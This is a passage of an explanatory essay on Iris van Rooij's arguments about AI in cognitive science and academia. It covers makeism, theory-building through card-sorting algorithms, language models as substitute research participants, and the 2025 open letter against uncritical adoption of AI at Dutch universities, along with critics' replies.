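Other researchers also distinguish ability from likeness to humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with people one cognitive ability at a time, and expects the systems to have processes that humans don't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that systems with superhuman skills may still fail at tasks chosen to be hard for a non-human design. Van Rooij and her co-authors write of "human-like or human-level" cognition as if one result covered both, but their definition measures only likeness. Many people use "AGI" to mean a machine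 that matches the breadth of human ability, and even a repaired theorem would leave open whether a machine could do that in an unhuman way.

AI systems may also share some weaknesses with people. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, longer reasoning makes models worse at learning an artificial grammar, recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions.

Van Rooij and her co-authors predict that rigorous tests will quickly reveal differences between AI systems and people. But a system could differ from people on some tasks and still approximately match human behaviour, and a weakness it shares with people is slight evidence that it does.

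A system could also be "wrong in exponentially many situations", as they put it, and still err only rarely. A string of 320 bits can encode about 2 × 10^96 different situations. A system that erred in only one in a million of them would be wrong in about 2 × 10^90, and its users might never notice.

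## Her case against AI hype in science, universities and teaching

Van Rooij's wider criticism begins in her own field, where many researchers now treat neural networks as models of the mind. She and her co-authors trace this to a view they call makeism. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, describe makeists as people who take computationalism to imply one or more of these claims:

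- (a) It is possible to make, or remake, cognition in a computer.
- (b) Someone who has made it can explain it.
- (c) Nobody can explain it without making it.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that all makeists accept (b) and that some add (c). They find makeist assumptions, often unstated, among early cognitive scientists. In the 1970s, for instance, Wendy Lehnert argued that no experiment could reveal how people answer even a simple question like "What's your name?", but that a program that tried to answer it would show where a theory failed. Van Rooij and her co-authors agree that a model's failures are informative. They reject the makeist project because they think the Ingenia theorem shows that (a) is false. Guerzhoy's objection that the proof does not concern human behaviour therefore applies to this part of their case. Their sorting example gives a reason to doubt (b) that does not depend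 on the theorem.

### Theory without makeing

Suppose a psychologist watches people put numbered cards in order. A theory of this capacity states a function that takes any set of cards and returns them in ascending order. Many algorithms compute this function. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order, while insertion sort takes one card at a time and slots it in among those already sorted. A brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out either. Ten algorithms and four kinds of machinery would give 40 theories that all fit the observation that people sort cards correctly.

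An engineer who builds a sorting machine may understand that machine but still not know how people sort. The idea that people compute the sorting function is also a conjecture, since people who sort ten cards correctly might do something else with a thousand.

The psychologist can make progress without building anything. There are about 8 × 10^81 ways to order 60 cards, so nobody could sort them by trying every order. But bubble sort needs at most 1,770 comparisons, so the function is tractable and the theory passes this test. If the function had been intractable, the psychologist would have had to revise the theory.

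Timing can narrow the options further. If the 60 cards are already in order, insertion sort makes only 59 comparisons, while selection sort still makes 1,770 because it searches all the remaining cards for the lowest one each time. People who finish much sooner when the cards are already in order are probably not using selection sort. But van Rooij and her co-authors stress that data will never single out one theory.

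They call this approach "theory without makeing". It allows computer simulations, for example to find out how a network might behave after damage, provided the researcher doesn't mistake the simulation for the mind. A makeist could reply that a full account of how people sort would include the algorithm, which anyone could then run as a program. For a capacity as simple as sorting, explaining and making are nearly the same thing. The difference matters more for language or reasoning, where researchers can study what the mind computes long before anyone could write the program.

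*Modern Alchemy* extends the argument to comparisons between neural networks and brains, using porcelain as an analogy. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain. They made a soft version in Florence around 1575, true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, and bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones, in 1794. Copying a substance means matching its relevant properties, such as whiteness and translucency. But two computers can compute the same function with different algorithms and parts, so resemblance is a poor guide to how either works. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who rely on correlations between network activity and brain activity treat the mind as a substance while claiming to believe it is a computer. Such a correlation may still be weak evidence for a model, but many other models could also produce it.

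### Decoys and artificial participants

Van Rooij and her co-authors argue that any AI system engineers make in the near future will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like but misleads anyone who treats it as a model of the mind. They apply this argument to proposals to replace human participants in psychology experiments with language models, which are cheap and can answer thousands of questionnaires in an afternoon.

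Van Rooij and Guest wrote *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to warn psychologists about this and other traps. They think psychology is vulnerable because its theories are weak and its researchers prize experimental effects, while AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories or even for minds. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that tech companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however much they spend on training. This claim depends on the theorem and on whether it applies to human behaviour.

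Guest argues in the same article that a model that predicts what people will say may not explain why they say it, just as people had tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. Guest also warns that researchers who let AI do their theorising could get stuck in existing theories and lose the skill of making new ones. Van Rooij partly blames the pressure on academics to publish as many papers as possible, since good science is slow.

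Another objection to artificial participants is practical. A model that matched people in a hundred past experiments might not match them in the next, and researchers can only find out by running that experiment with people. The model could still help a researcher try out a questionnaire before the real study, when a wrong answer does little harm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence*, in the journal that published van Rooij and Guest's article, lists several similarly modest uses, including preparing study materials and analysing recordings of behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest are stricter, and in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* they also criticise psychologists who accept without question the case for handing programming and writing to AI.

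Andrew Lampinen, who works in both AI and cognitive science, thinks psychologists have more to gain from these systems. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he argues that richer experience changes what a learner can do. In one experiment he describes, artificial agents learned language either from still images or by acting in a simulated three-dimensional world. Those that had acted in the world handled new combinations of words much better, with 100% accuracy. Lampinen concludes that narrow laboratory tasks can mislead researchers about minds that developed in a rich environment. For example, a researcher who believes that the mind runs on logic will tend to design a logic puzzle and then find that a logical model solves it.

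Van Rooij could accept much of this. Researchers can train the same learner in two environments to find out what a mechanism could do, without believing that the agent is a mind. She and Lampinen disagree about what a theory needs. Lampinen wants researchers to link simple explanations to models that can perform the same range of natural tasks as people. This demand is close to (c), and nobody could meet it if the theorem applied to human behaviour.

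A commenter on Lampinen's post, who studies human vision, defended narrow experiments on the grounds that people bring a lifetime of rich experience to the laboratory. An artificial stimulus can therefore reveal which solution their brains have reached, and a network that responds differently has a different solution. The commenter added that many networks need orders of magnitude more data than people do. These points support van Rooij's demand for stricter tests but don't show that every network will fail them.

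### From plagiarism to resistance

Van Rooij published her first essay against chatbots, *Against automated plagiarism*, on her blog on 29 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that chatbots rework other people's writing without crediting it, so academics who use the output as their own take part in plagiarism, even if they don't intend to copy anyone.

A generated sentence may not derive from any one person's work, which makes it hard to say who has been wronged. But scholars also cite sources so that readers can trace a claim and check it. An academic who takes an idea from a chatbot often can't say where it came from, and this is a problem even if nobody owns the idea.

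In *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*, which followed on 14 January 2023, she argued that academics were helping to promote these products when they should have been resisting them. Both essays came before the theorem, and neither depends on it. The theorem concerns whether AGI is inevitable, whereas a university's use of chatbots depends on what its board, staff and students decide. They could adopt or refuse a chatbot whether or not it resembled a human mind.

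### The open letter and the position paper

On 27 June 2025, van Rooij, Guest and 29 other academics addressed an *Open Letter* (2025) to the Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. They asked them to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies and made five demands:

- Resist the introduction of AI into university software, whether it comes from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple.
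- Ban students from using AI for assignments, as universities already ban essay mills.
- Stop normalising AI hype and the industry's false claims.
- Strengthen the academic freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use.
- Support critical thinking about AI, free from conflicts of interest caused by industry funding.

The first signatories included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and education researchers, as well as Ronald de Haan, who co-authored the theorem. By late September more than 1,200 people had signed, including students and support staff.

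Their main reason is that students go to university to learn how to deal with problems that nobody has solved before, and they need time to form their own opinions. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has skipped that practice. This argument applies even when the essay is good. If anything, it gets stronger as the systems improve, because students then have more reason to use them and teachers have more trouble noticing.

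The signatories also argue that AI models are by construction "unconcerned with truth", so their output is at best accidentally true. This is less convincing, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, yet a good one's readings are not right by accident. How far to trust a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong and whether users can catch the errors. The claim that these technologies lack their advertised capacities also needs rechecking with each new model.

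The demand for academic freedom is in tension with the ban. The signatories want staff to be free to enforce the letter's principles, but the ban would stop a lecturer from assigning students to critique a chatbot's answer.

In September 2025, Guest, Suarez and 16 colleagues, including van Rooij, set out the case at greater length in a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They reject the common assumptions that everyone must embrace the future, that the present wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that all students either cheat with AI or need it. They also object to phrases such as "generative AI", which they think dazzle people and deflect scrutiny.

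Consent is one of their central concerns. Universiteit Leiden's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026), the notice for a seminar on the paper, mentions software updates that add chatbots without giving staff and students a say. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest says that many students would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools at universities. Guest and van Rooij also compare AI companies with the tobacco industry, which long cited university research it had paid for as evidence that its products were healthy. Van Rooij fears that AI companies' funding will distort research in the same way. The comparison is a good reason to scrutinise results that AI companies have paid for, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

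Later that month, with Dutch elections approaching, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an article of scientists' policy ideas. Van Rooij had not been asked to contribute, so she responded online. In *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI"), Van Rooij (2025) argues that anyone who takes that phrase seriously must admit the harm that AI hype does. She considers it a form of whitewashing when researchers profit from the hype but keep quiet about what goes wrong. She also accuses Universiteiten van Nederland and the unions AOb and FNV of pushing AI into academic work without the consent of staff and students.

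Egon Willighagen, a researcher at Maastricht University, wrote a sympathetic but critical commentary, *AI Technologies in Academia*. He noted that the letter does not define AI, and he rejected a literal ban in the classroom because it matters when and how students use the tools. He agreed that students must not use AI to write essays that test their learning, but he suspected that a ban could distract universities from asking whether such essays are still a good test. He ended by urging readers to sign the letter.

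Willighagen also thought the letter could appeal only to the spirit of the EU's AI Act, because the Act does not apply to academia. But the exemption he quotes covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it does not cover a general-purpose chatbot in a classroom.

Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian specialist in online learning, was less sympathetic. He wrote that AI is the most criticised technology he has seen in his career, and that it therefore makes little sense to call its adoption uncritical. But a university can buy a chatbot without much debate even if many of its staff criticise the technology. His other objection is harder to answer. The position paper appeals to values such as openness, sustainability and inclusion, and Downes thinks its authors would serve those values better by defending them directly than by attacking AI.

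### Does AI harm learning?

The letter's signatories write that "AI use has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". Their reading list includes Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a survey study in which people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. This correlation doesn't show whether the tools weakened people's thinking or weaker thinkers relied on them more. A trial that let a randomly chosen half of the students use a tool would test this better.

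Whether AI hinders learning may also depend on how it is used. The proposed ban concerns assignments that a chatbot could do for the student, whereas a tutoring program that sets exercises and checks the answers is meant to make students practise. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. A correlational study supports a warning that AI may hinder learning, but not the general claim that it does.

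### Critical AI literacy

Van Rooij and Marcela Suarez lead a project on critical AI literacy at Radboud's School of Artificial Intelligence. They use the term for the knowledge people need to judge what "AI" means in a given case and whether to use or refuse it. With Guest, they described five dimensions of this literacy in *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies* (2025): conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respect for expertise and slow science.

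Conceptual clarity matters because people use "AI" for different things. It can mean the idea that machines could be intelligent, a particular system such as a chess program, or a field of research, and it can also serve as a label that helps to sell products and win funding. Someone who hears that a university must "invest in AI" should ask which of these the speaker means, since it could mean hiring a logician or buying chatbot licences. Decoloniality involves questioning dominant views and practices that harm others. The open letter's reading list includes the case of Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour for making ChatGPT's output less toxic.

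The project also covers research. Van Rooij sat on the committee that wrote the *Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity 2027*. Its new Standard 8 requires researchers to ensure that their use of technologies "aligns with the principles and standards set out in this Code". In *Critical AI Literacy for Research Integrity*, van Rooij (2026) announced a workshop on the standard at a symposium in Nijmegen on 3 December 2026. Participants would learn the different meanings of "AI" and how to develop or find the expertise to judge whether a given technology is compatible with the code.

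Standard 8 doesn't mention AI, and it is much less demanding than the open letter. It doesn't ban a technology or imply that researchers should adopt it, and they can apply it without taking a position on whether AGI is possible. A psychologist would have to show that the results still met the code's standards whether she used a language model to replace participants or only to tidy up a questionnaire.
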